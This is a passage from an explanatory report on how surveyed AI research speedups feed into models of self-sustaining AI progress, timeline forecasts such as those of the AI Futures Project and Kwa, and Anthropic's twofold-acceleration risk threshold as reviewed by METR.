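- *m* is the elasticity of research effort to AI capability. Research effort here combines human researchers, AI researchers and compute for experiments into one quantity.
- *e* is the elasticity of new improvements to research effort.

Multiplying these gives the strength of the loop, so progress is self-sustaining if

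*d* + *e* × *m* × *k* > 1.

Subtracting *d* from both sides and dividing by 1 − *d* turns this into the form that Cunningham and colleagues use:

[*e* ÷ (1 − *d*)] × *m* × *k* > 1.

The first term, called the return to research, is higher when extra effort produces more improvements and lower when improvements quickly get harder to find. For example, if *e* and *d* are both 0.5, the return is 1.

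### Where the 15% comes from

A forecaster can calculate the return to research without knowing *e* and *d* separately. If algorithmic efficiency has grown at a steady rate, companies' extra effort must have just offset the growing difficulty of research. This means *e* × *g*R = (1 − *d*) × *g*A, where *g*R and *g*A are the growth rates of research effort and algorithmic efficiency. The return to research is therefore *g*A ÷ *g*R.

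The calibration bases *g*A on a 2024 estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. *g*R should be the average growth of all research inputs, weighted by what companies spend on them. Staff at leading AI companies have grown two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold, so Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort also triples each year. The return to research is then ln(3) ÷ ln(3), or 1.

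The value of *k* comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index. Across models, the index rises by about 6.5 points each time training compute grows by a factor of 2.72 (the base of natural logarithms), or 4.5 points per doubling. Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms raise capability in the same way as more compute, so they use 6.5 for *k*. The index's scale is arbitrary (Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150), but this doesn't affect the test, because doubling every score would double *k* and halve the effect of each point on research effort.

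With these two values, the condition is *m* > 1 ÷ 6.5, or 0.154. Each ECI point must raise research effort by about 15%. (As an ordinary compounded percentage it would be nearly 17%, but logarithms are easier to add up and compare.)

At these rates, a year of progress makes algorithms three times as efficient, which adds 7.1 points to the ECI. The algorithms are also harder to improve by then, so keeping up the same pace takes three times the research effort. So far, companies have supplied most of the extra effort by hiring people and buying chips. Progress would reach the self-sustaining threshold if the 7.1-point gain tripled research effort without any new people or chips.

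Cunningham and colleagues give the example of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which they put one point apart. Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive. The exact gap is uncertain because scores change as Epoch AI adds data. In Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, the models are 1.8 points apart, so the switch would have to make research almost a third more productive.

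### The survey's part in the calculation

Cunningham and colleagues use the survey to test whether AI comes close to adding 15% per point. They assume an uplift of 1x for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, because studies had not clearly shown any benefit at that time. They assign the 4x from Anthropic's staff poll to Claude Opus 4.8, which is 16 points higher. On these assumptions, uplift grew by ln(4) ÷ 16 = 0.087 per point, or about 9%.

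The table repeats the calculation for lower figures, including METR's 1.4x to 2x for value and 3x for speed. Loop strength is the product of all three terms, and acceleration is self-sustaining only if it exceeds 1.

| Uplift after 16 ECI points | Gain per point | Loop strength | Long-run growth of algorithmic efficiency, relative to no loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4x | 2% | 0.14 | 1.16x |
| 2x | 4% | 0.28 | 1.39x |
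| 3x | 7% | 0.45 | 1.81x |
| 4x | 9% | 0.56 | 2.29x |
| 11x to 12x | 15% | 1 | No steady rate |

Anthropic's staff would have had to report an uplift of 11x or 12x to reach the threshold. Even 4x is not enough, so if staff inflated their answers and the true figure is 2x, the loop is even further from sustaining itself. Someone who rejects the conclusion that the loop is not self-sustaining has to argue that the survey figure is far too low, or that something else in the calculation is wrong.

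Inflated answers do affect the conclusion in the last column. A loop below the threshold can still make progress much faster, as long as people and chips keep being added. In the same equations, with constant elasticities and fixed training compute, the loop multiplies the long-run growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by 1 ÷ (1 − loop strength). A true uplift of 4x would more than double that growth rate, while 1.4x would raise it by only 16%. Forecasters therefore still need an accurate uplift figure to predict how fast AI will improve, even if they don't need one to predict whether the loop passes the threshold.

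Errors in the ECI scores are unlikely to reverse the result. Epoch AI gives 90% intervals of 139.7 to 143.1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 155.6 to 159.8 for Opus 4.8. The smallest gap these intervals allow is 12.5 points. With that gap, an uplift of 4x would mean 11% per point, and the surveyed uplift would have had to be almost 7x to reach the threshold.

The calculation also pairs the survey with the wrong model. Anthropic's staff were judging Claude Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8, and Epoch AI's list has no score for Mythos Preview. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on that model's system card, reports that Opus 4.8 is exactly on the trend line in Anthropic's own version of the index and that Mythos Preview is an outlier. Mythos Preview was above the trend, so it may well be more capable than Opus 4.8. If it were 20 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the gain would be 7% per point.

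The assumption of no uplift in February 2025 matters because Anthropic asked staff to compare working with AI to working without it, not to working with the tools they had a year earlier. If AI already helped in February 2025, some of the 4x came before the 16-point gain. METR's respondents recalled an uplift of 1.3x for March 2025, which would leave growth of 3.1x, or 7% per point. If AI slowed people down to 0.84x their normal speed, as in METR's first trial, growth would be 4.8x, or 10% per point. A final uplift of 4x would meet the threshold only if AI had slowed researchers to about a third of their normal speed in early 2025.

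### An average can hide a rising slope

The condition depends on how much the next ECI point will increase uplift, but 9% is the average increase per point over the last 16 points. Suppose uplift doubled over the first 12 of those points and doubled again over the last four. It would then have grown by 6% per point during the first doubling and 17% per point during the second, and 17% is above the threshold.

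A more gradual rise can have the same effect. If the gain per point started at zero and grew evenly, the latest points would each add twice the average. With a final uplift of 4x, they would each add 17%. The survey figure needed to reach the threshold would fall from nearly 12x to 3.4x. Inflated answers could then change the result, because a true uplift of 3x would fail the test and one of 4x would pass.

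Cunningham and colleagues think the slope is probably rising. They point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, neither of which was much use in research. There is also no reason for every ECI point to be equally useful. The scale is linear in that gains of the same size should be equally impressive, but as Epoch AI notes, other things people care about needn't rise in proportion.

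Anthropic's surveys seem to show the rise. The mean uplift was 2.52x in the survey on Claude Opus 4.6, which scores 155.0. If the 4x figure is for Opus 4.8, which scores 157.7, then uplift grew by 7% per point up to Opus 4.6 and 17% per point after it.

But this is very weak evidence. The two surveys aren't comparable, and the calculation divides by a gap of only 2.7 points between models whose 90% intervals overlap. If the gap were five points, the recent slope would be 9%. To see whether the slope has changed, a forecaster has to compare models released close together, where errors in the index matter most.

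METR's survey instead suggests a falling slope. Respondents thought uplift had risen from 1.3x to 2x in the year to March 2026, and expected it to reach 2.5x a year later. The best available models have gained about 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, when reasoning models (which work through a problem before answering) appeared. At that pace, the answers imply that uplift grew by 3% per ECI point in the first year and would grow by 1.6% per point in the second. These figures rest on recollections and forecasts, so they don't rule out a rising slope inside AI companies.

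### A higher return to research

The threshold could also be lower than 15%. If the return to research were about 1.8 instead of 1, each ECI point would need to add only 9%, and a true uplift of 4x would be just enough to meet the threshold. With research effort still tripling every year, a return of 1.8 would require algorithmic progress of about 7x a year.

That is well within the range of published estimates. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho reviews attempts to measure how quickly better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Ho's best guess, which Ho says might change from one day to the next, is 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. Ho is also the lead author of the 2024 study from which the calibration takes its 3x. The table keeps the growth of research effort at 3x and varies only the rate of algorithmic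 progress.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Return to research | Gain needed per ECI point | Uplift needed after 16 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 0.63 | 24% | about 50x |
| 3x | 1 | 15% | about 12x |
| 10x | 2.1 | 7% | about 3.2x |
| 50x | 3.6 | 4% | about 2x |

Under Ho's best guess, Anthropic's 4x would pass the test and METR's value figures would not. So whether we can safely ignore inflation in the survey depends on a number that doesn't come from surveys.

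The other inputs limit what this number can be. If the ECI rises by 6.5 points for each 2.72-fold increase in compute, then gaining 14 points a year takes an 8.6-fold annual increase in training compute and algorithmic efficiency combined. Training compute has historically grown four- to fivefold a year, which would leave only about a twofold increase for algorithms. Algorithmic progress near tenfold a year fits the trend only if training compute has almost stopped growing. That may have happened, since Ho observes that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute.

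Some of the measured progress may also depend on using more compute. Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called an LSTM. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute in small training runs and 26 times less in runs about 30 times larger. A company could therefore measure rising efficiency just by training bigger models, without inventing anything new. These gains would stop if compute stopped growing, so they shouldn't count towards self-sustaining acceleration. If they made up half of a 10x annual gain in logarithmic terms, research would account for about 3.2x, and the threshold would be back at 15%.

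Cunningham and colleagues give a reason not to rely too heavily on this. Researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to have more compute each year. If their compute were fixed, they might look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do. Ho is more sceptical and, after weighing both effects, considers an explosion in AI software less likely than before, though still possible.

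Growth in research effort is uncertain too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort had been growing tenfold a year while algorithms improved threefold, the return would be 0.48 and the threshold 32%. The calibration excludes this recent growth because its estimate of algorithmic progress dates from 2024 and because nobody outside the companies knows how much they spend on AI for research.

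### Workers' uplift is not total research effort

The survey's 4x is also a different quantity from *m*. It describes how much more productive AI makes Anthropic's technical staff, who are only one input to research, while *m* describes how total research effort responds to capability. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 for labour, a 4x uplift in staff productivity raises research effort 2.14-fold, or just under 5% per ECI point instead of 9%. With the same exponent, staff would have to become nearly 90 times as productive over 16 points to reach the threshold.

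A survey of staff may entirely miss some of the research that AI does. An agent might design and run experiments overnight that no employee counts as part of their own output. The company could then get much more research done while its staff truthfully report the same uplift as before. As agents do more by themselves, the survey will capture less of what AI contributes.

More use of agents can also make the survey figure misleading in the opposite direction. The condition depends on how much better models would add if compute were fixed. Suppose a researcher has gone from running one agent to ten on newly bought chips. Part of the researcher's uplift then comes from the chips, but the calculation counts all of it as an effect of the rise in the ECI. If the company had instead moved the chips over from experiments, total compute would not have changed, but the company would have fewer experiments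 to learn from.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest another way to estimate *m* that doesn't depend on people's opinions of their own productivity. It uses the trade-off between better models and more copies of the same model. Estimates from 2023 imply that one extra ECI point is worth about as much as 15% to 30% more copies. If companies spend their research budgets sensibly, each extra point raises total research effort by this percentage multiplied by the share of the budget spent on running AI researchers.

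If 10% of the budget went to running AI, *m* would be only 1.5% to 3%. For *m* to reach 15%, more than half the budget would have to go to running AI at the upper estimate of 30%, and even the whole budget would not quite be enough at the lower estimate. This supports the negative conclusion without using a survey, but the trade-off estimates are old and combine two studies of different tasks and models, and nobody outside the companies knows the budget share. Also, if the return to research is 2.1, a share of about a quarter could be enough at the upper estimate.

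The calibration also leaves out a second loop, in which AI finds ways to run models with less compute. A company could then run more AI researchers on the same chips, and these could make both training and running models more efficient. The two loops add together, so progress could become self-sustaining even if the first loop is too weak alone. Cunningham and colleagues think the second loop is weak for now. In a METR experiment on speeding up the training of a small language model, agents found cheap improvements at first but made little further progress after a few thousand dollars per run. People cost about $2,500 for each 1% of speedup, and their returns fell much more slowly. However, the curve for the agents comes from a single run on one task, so it is weak evidence about research at a large company.

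There is also an economic feedback loop, in which more capable AI brings in more money to spend on chips and data. The calibration omits this loop because it is slower. Including it could only make an acceleration easier to reach.

Cunningham and colleagues have almost no evidence for *m* because studies of uplift usually report how much AI helps, but not how much more it helps when a model gains a given number of ECI points. In a July 2026 research note, two of the paper's nine authors describe the calibration as "very loose and meant to be a first draft" (METR, 2026). They call the effect of capabilities on algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship in the model and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

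## Reported speedups as inputs to AI timeline models

Cunningham and colleagues asked whether AI progress could sustain its own acceleration. Other modellers forecast the date of a milestone, and they use today's uplift in one of three ways: they extrapolate it, require a curve of growing automation to pass through it, or leave it out of the model and check the output against it. The AI Futures Project has done all three, and its first estimate drew on answers from a handful of researchers.

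### The survey of four researchers

The group's scenario *AI 2027* came with estimates of the overall research speedup from AI: 1.05x in December 2024, 1.13x in April 2025 and 1.30x in December 2025. In a survey before publication, the group asked four researchers at frontier AI companies how much AI was speeding up algorithmic progress across their whole company, not just their own work. They put the speedup at about 1.1x to 1.2x.

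In 2025 a reader argued that the true figure was closer to 2x. The reader knew a researcher who claimed to work two to ten times as fast with AI, and the head of an 80-person engineering company who said engineering was no longer a bottleneck. The reader also said the survey was out of date, because most answers dated from November 2024, before it was clear that newer models were improving faster.

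The group replied with the individual answers, which were 1.05x to 1.1x, 1.15x, 1.2x, 1.3x and 2x, with a median of 1.2x. One of these came from a former frontier researcher. If anything, the group thought the answers were too high. Researchers tend to forget how much progress depends on compute, and at least two respondents seemed to have confused their own productivity with the company's progress. But the group agreed that a new survey would probably find a median of at least 1.33x. The reader no longer considered 2x the most likely figure but still thought that more than 1.5x was plausible.

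The reader also asked how a survey median of 1.2x had become 1.05x in the scenario. The group said that it had estimated the scenario's figures mostly independently, and that they used a later baseline (AI from 2023 instead of 2022). The gap is still large. Even if all the respondents had mistakenly answered about labour, Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 would only reduce 1.2x to 1.11x, and some of them had presumably allowed for compute already. The reader suggested that forecasters should settle such corrections before they see the answers, which seems right. The group has since lowered its estimate of uplift at the start of the scenario, moving further from the reader's view.

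### How the AI Futures model uses uplift

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts when an Automated Coder will arrive. The group now defines this as an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the first version, from December 2025, the forecast date depended mainly on METR's time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task that an AI system can complete with a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

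That version of the model used an uplift estimate to set one point on its automation curve. The group estimated that AI was worth having 1.8 times as many software engineers. In the model, this counts as a speedup of only √1.8, or 1.34x, because adding people in parallel brings diminishing returns.

How a model uses an uplift figure can matter as much as the figure itself. With median parameters, the new model put full coding automation about five years later than the *AI 2027* model did. About two of those years came from a smaller effect of AI on research before that point. The old model implicitly assumed that a permanent 2x speedup would double the growth rate of software efficiency forever, even though improvements get harder to find.

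Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, already preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, but no one had measured it well every six months. His median forecast for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 by the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August 2026, the project made uplift one of three methods for forecasting the date, alongside time horizons and AI companies' revenue, and gave it the most weight.

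The simplest form of the new method needs three numbers. These are Kokotajlo's medians:

- Coding uplift today is 2x.
- Uplift minus one doubles every five months.
- Uplift reaches 20x when an Automated Coder arrives.

Subtracting one from the speedup gives the gain from AI, which is zero when AI makes no difference. To get from a 2x to a 20x speedup, the gain must grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings. At five months per doubling, that is 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder would arrive around May 2028. The table shows how many months it would take with other inputs.

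| Coding uplift today | Gain doubles every 3.5 months | Every 5 months | Every 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | 31 | 44 | 89 |
| 1.4x | 19 | 28 | 56 |
| 2x | 15 | 21 | 42 |
| 4x | 9 | 13 | 27 |

Halving today's gain delays the forecast date by one doubling time, but halving the growth rate doubles the wait. The threshold matters less, since using the 32x threshold from the full model's median case would add less than four months to Kokotajlo's 21 months.

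Kokotajlo based the 2x figure on several sources. The 1.04x from METR's second trial served as a rough lower bound, and Anthropic's 4x was the highest figure. Greenblatt had privately estimated 1.7x for all AI research labour, and the speedup for coding alone is presumably higher.

The five-month doubling time relies more heavily on surveys. Anthropic's staff reported a median speedup of 1.25x for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and a geometric mean of 4x for Mythos Preview about seven months later. The gain, meaning the multiplier minus one, grew twelvefold from 0.25 to 3, so it doubled about every two months. Because Mythos Preview was above the long-term trend in capabilities, the group instead used the date when the trend would have reached its level, which lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly in deference to Greenblatt and to a colleague,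 Eli Lifland, who both thought growth was slower.

Those two surveys are a weak basis for a growth rate. One gives a median for people picked from the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code, and the other gives a geometric mean for 130 staff. The result is also very sensitive to the first figure, because a small change in an uplift near 1x makes a large proportional change in the gain. If the staff had said 1.5x instead of 1.25x, the corrected doubling time would have been 4.9 months. The answers METR's respondents gave for March 2025 and March 2026 imply even slower growth, with a doubling time of about seven months, and their forecast for the following year implies a doubling time of 20 months.

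Greenblatt's forecast depends much more on the level of the speedup. In the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt estimates that accepting Anthropic's 4x figure would cut the median time to an Automated Coder from four years to about 1.3 years. In the three-number model, replacing Greenblatt's 1.55x with 4x shortens the forecast by only a year if the gain doubles every five months. Greenblatt would revise the forecast mainly because a 4x speedup would imply that AI is already closer to the milestone, not because it would make progress faster.

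The full AI Futures model also includes growth in compute and staff, and its doubling time shortens as AI takes over more coding. A reader of the AI Futures Project's update quoted October 2027 as the result for Kokotajlo's uplift-based version, with an 80% interval from November 2026 to May 2031. That version had a weight of 49.9% in the combined forecast. These dates assume that companies move as fast as technically feasible.

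The update also corrected double counting. Earlier versions had treated the current pace of progress as the pace humans would manage without AI. If AI already speeds up research, that pace includes AI's contribution, and a model that adds the speedup again will predict an Automated Coder too early. This error grows with the size of the current speedup.

### Can a speedup mark full automation?

In the same comments, a reader objected to the 20x threshold on the grounds that AI could make programmers 20 times as productive and still produce nothing without them, in which case no company would choose to lose its programmers. Another person replied that AI is taking over coding gradually, so uplift is a reasonable proxy for how close AI is to doing all the work.

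The proxy works only if the last tasks are no harder to automate than the trend suggests. If people and AI can't substitute for each other across tasks, and AI does its share instantly, a 20x speedup means AI does 95% of the work. The remaining 5% might include deciding what to build, which the objector thought a company without programmers would struggle to do. But the objector also thought the 32x threshold could be too high, because managers might start giving work directly to AI well before programmers reach it.

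The AI Futures Project is somewhat encouraged that its methods based on uplift, time horizons and revenue all gave similar dates. But the same forecasters chose the parameters for all three. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, although Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results beforehand. They acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. The agreement would be stronger evidence if a separate group had set up each method.

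### Kwa's simpler model

Kwa's alternative, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), has eight parameters instead of 33. Its main variable is *f*, the fraction of AI research tasks that AI can do. People do the rest, and no task can substitute for another, so

uplift = 1 ÷ (1 − *f*).

Kwa put *f* at 0.25 to 0.5 in January 2026, which implies an uplift of 1.33x to 2x. Like most of the model's inputs, this was an educated guess based on other models and on asking around. Kwa's later calculation from Anthropic's code output, which covers a later period, gives 2.83x if researchers spend half their time coding. The model's uplift is the parallel kind, so a survey answer expressed as a number of copies of a worker fits it better than one expressed in months.

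From that starting point, *f* follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute (the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) grows. Kwa assumes that effective compute must grow by a factor of 4.5 to 67 for *f* to rise from 50% to 73%, which would raise uplift from 2x to 3.7x. The median simulation reaches 99% automation in 2032.

In Kwa's sensitivity analysis, the starting value of *f* has only a modest effect on that date. The steepness of the curve and the rate at which research gets harder matter much more. A rough calculation shows why, assuming effective compute keeps growing 13-fold a year, its rate in January 2026 according to METR (fivefold from better algorithms and 2.6-fold from more compute). With an intermediate steepness, starting at 2x instead of 1.33x brings 99% automation forward by 1.2 years. With an intermediate start of 1.6x, 99% automation takes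 three years on Kwa's steepest curve and more than eight on the flattest.

Uplift still matters to the model because comparing it at two levels of capability is one way to estimate the steepness. Kwa lists repeated uplift studies among the possible sources for that estimate. An error that changes between two surveys would therefore affect the steepness, the more sensitive parameter.

### Uplift or time horizons

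Kwa built the model partly to avoid relying on time horizons. The December version of the AI Futures model has a parameter for whether each doubling of the time horizon is harder or easier than the last. Changing it can move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa thinks time horizons are too poorly defined to determine that parameter, and that even rough estimates of uplift would narrow the range of dates.

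In discussing the model, Kwa supposed that uplift was 1.6x at the start of 2026, so *f* was 37.5%, and that *f* was at most 20% a year earlier. An increase that fast requires a fairly steep automation curve. Extending the curve, Kwa found that AI would do 95% of AI research once its time horizon reached 14 years of human work. The AI Futures Project's median requirement for an Automated Coder had been 125 years. By Kwa's argument, two rough estimates of uplift are enough to make the latest dates unlikely.

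One of the AI Futures forecasters doubted that uplift gives much tighter estimates, because there was little evidence about its current level or the shape of its trend. The example supports this objection, since Kwa took the 1.6x figure from the project's website, which was out of date and should have read 1.8x. That correction alone makes the curve a third steeper. After discussing it, Kwa and the forecaster agreed that uplift could plausibly be the better measure by the end of 2026.

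Another commenter questioned whether a narrower range is an improvement. If nobody knows how hard the last tasks will be to automate, a wide range of dates may be accurate. Kwa replied that a model's range need not include every doubt its author has, and that Kwa's own view was more uncertain than the model's.

By August, the AI Futures Project largely agreed with Kwa. It prefers uplift because it is clearer what value corresponds to an Automated Coder and the trend is closer to exponential, though it grants that time horizons are easier to measure. Uplift seems the better quantity to extrapolate. But Kokotajlo had hoped for a series of high-quality studies, and the project relied on two dissimilar staff surveys and the judgement of a few forecasters when it made the change.

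### How inflated answers change the date

For example, METR's respondents recalled an uplift of 1.3x for March 2025 and reported 2x for March 2026, an increase of 54% in a year. If uplift keeps growing at that rate, it will reach 10x about 3.7 years after March 2026 (ln(10 ÷ 2) ÷ ln(2 ÷ 1.3)).

If every answer is 20% too high, the survey has a level bias. The true figures are 1.08x and 1.67x, which also differ by 54%, so the trend has the same slope but starts lower. Reaching 10x then takes 4.2 years, only about five months longer than the reported figures imply.

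If true uplift is instead the square root of the reported figure, the two values become 1.14x and 1.41x. Larger answers are then more inflated than smaller ones, so true growth is only 24% a year and reaching 10x takes about nine years. This slope bias could arise even if no one misjudged their work. Under the AI Futures Project's conversion, a modeller would make exactly this error by treating a reported number of copies of a worker as a speedup.

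The last column of the table repeats the calculation with the project's assumption that the gain, not uplift itself, grows at a constant rate.

| If the answers are | True uplift in 2025 and 2026 | Years to 10x if uplift grows at a constant rate | Years to 10x if the gain does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1.3x, 2x | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| 20% too high | 1.08x, 1.67x | 4.2 | 1.3 |
| The square of true uplift | 1.14x, 1.41x | 9.1 | 2.8 |

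Correcting for the 20% inflation in reported speedups makes the forecast date on the project's curve earlier. This is because the correction removes nearly all of the 2025 gain, so the gain appears to have grown eightfold in a year instead of a little over threefold.

The AI Futures Project defends its use of Anthropic's surveys by arguing that, although staff probably overestimate uplift, the doubling time is still short unless their bias has grown a lot. This holds if staff always exaggerate the gain (uplift minus one) by the same factor. If they exaggerate uplift itself by a constant 20%, the true doubling time is about two months instead of 3.5. If they report the square of the true uplift, it is about four months. A forecaster who assumes a constant bias must therefore say which quantity it applies to.

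METR's two answers aren't enough to determine which curve is right. Each curve has two adjustable numbers, a level and a growth rate, so it can pass exactly through any two points. Both curves fit 1.3x and 2x, but the dates they give for 10x uplift differ by almost two years.

The two answers are also not independent, since the same people gave both in one sitting. Surveying more people would reduce random error in the two medians but would not remove a mistake that most respondents carry from one answer to the other.

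A later survey could distinguish between the curves. For March 2027, constant growth in uplift predicts 3.1x and constant growth in the gain predicts 4.3x, while METR's respondents expected 2.5x. If their next answers matched either curve, that curve would have passed a test of predicting what workers report, but not yet of predicting how much AI helps them.

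## Anthropic's twofold acceleration threshold: surveys against other evidence

Like forecasters, Anthropic needs to estimate how much AI speeds up research, in its case to judge how dangerous its own models are. In February 2026, one such judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. By November, METR had spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data, and it gave staff polls very little weight.

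### What has to double

Anthropic's voluntary policy on catastrophic risks includes a threshold for AI that automates research. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, there are two ways to reach it. Anthropic's models could become able to replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress could accelerate dramatically. The acceleration counts as dramatic if both of these conditions hold:

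- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the rate they would without significant help from AI. The pace must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect in that case and the fastest rate it has observed over at least three generations of models.
- It is plausible that the doubling is substantially due to the automation of research or engineering, and not to more staff, more compute or general productivity. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

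Doubling the rate means making as much progress in one year as in two years at the old pace. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each used to triple every year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the rate, the yearly gain would be 81-fold.

Anthropic notes that doubling overall progress is different from doubling researchers' productivity. Greenblatt calculates that staff would have to become about 5.3 times as productive for overall progress to double (see the earlier section on the pace of research). A survey figure of 2x, or even 4x, would therefore not put the company over the threshold.

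If Anthropic crosses the threshold, it plans to carry out ambitious security research, keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for threats, test its models' alignment systematically, and publish risk reports that at least one disinterested outsider has reviewed. The plan doesn't include a pause. Anthropic also recommends that any developer at this point make a strong argument that even attackers backed by major states couldn't use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. However, it says it can't commit to following its industry-wide recommendations if other developers don't.

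### The February survey

In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) put the risk of a catastrophe from automated research at "very low" because Claude Opus 4.6 was far from able to do all of the company's AI research. But Anthropic's tests could no longer show this clearly. Opus 4.6 scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in one set. For another set, Anthropic had decided beforehand that only a score below 0.6 would rule out the possibility that a model was as good as an entry-level researcher, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.613.

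That left the survey that had also produced the median uplift of 2x for Opus 4.6. Its main question was whether Opus 4.6, with three months of improvements to the tools around it, could more likely than not serve as a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 respondents thought so. Staff said the model couldn't manage a vague, week-long task by itself and didn't know enough about the organisation to set priorities.

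In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR's main objections were these:

- The lowest answer on offer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If every respondent had privately put the chance at 40%, Anthropic would have got the same result, and a 40% chance is not very low.
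- Staff may not be able to judge such questions accurately. METR cited its own 2025 trial, and was especially doubtful that people could judge the limits of a model they had not used much.
- The title and opening lines told staff that Anthropic would use the survey to help rule a higher risk level in or out. One table asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR considered this a minor problem, along with the small sample.
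- Five of the 16 had at first given a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, which could have pushed them towards the less alarming answer. METR saw only summaries of these conversations, but they gave it no reason to suspect strong pressure.

METR also thought that Anthropic was wrong to focus on ruling out models that could replace a researcher outright. Progress might become much faster without such a model if AI wrote all the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people still chose the direction of research.

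The uplift answers in the same survey are more relevant to acceleration, but they ranged from 1.3x to 8x. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, those answers correspond to research going 1.2 to 3.1 times as fast. The median answer, 2x, works out to about 1.5 times as fast, well short of a doubling.

METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. By May, people had been using the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research, and METR had its own test results. METR said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report.

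Anthropic accepted one factual point, that it had counted one of the five people it contacted among those who thought the model fell short, even though that person had never directly answered the question. METR expected Anthropic to correct this. Anthropic had already explained in the model's system card that the other changed answers came from respondents who had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It also expected such assessments to become "substantially more ambiguous".

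### An estimate just below two

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but probably not twice as fast.

Anthropic also wrote that it was "less confident in this assessment" than before, SiliconANGLE reported. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's best task-based tests were no longer informative because its models did too well on them.

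METR read a private version of the report that was less reassuring. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

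That seems right. Nobody can measure the pace of AI progress precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2, so a reader told only that the factor was below 2 could not know how close the decision was. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed what it calls Anthropic's "early warning threshold".

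### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR published that review alongside a much larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with effort equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models for the work. Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training compute and headcount, its own analyses of the speedup from AI, and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

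Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny and Brinsa both report that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. This interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not other sources such as the choice of models and the assumed distribution of task difficulty. Other reasonable choices gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well.

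When METR included models from all developers, the factor fell to 1.4. METR said the difference could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that including unreleased internal models raises the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier system card, to 1.9, and makes it hard to argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at the old pace. One could still argue that from the public models alone.

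METR also looked at informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji. On average, staff said that Anthropic's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work in October. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Slack shows everyone who chose which emoji, so these polls are more exposed to pressure from colleagues than an anonymous survey would be. They also concern speed, which can rise far more than the value of the work.

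Interviews were also useful because staff could describe what had changed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speedup.

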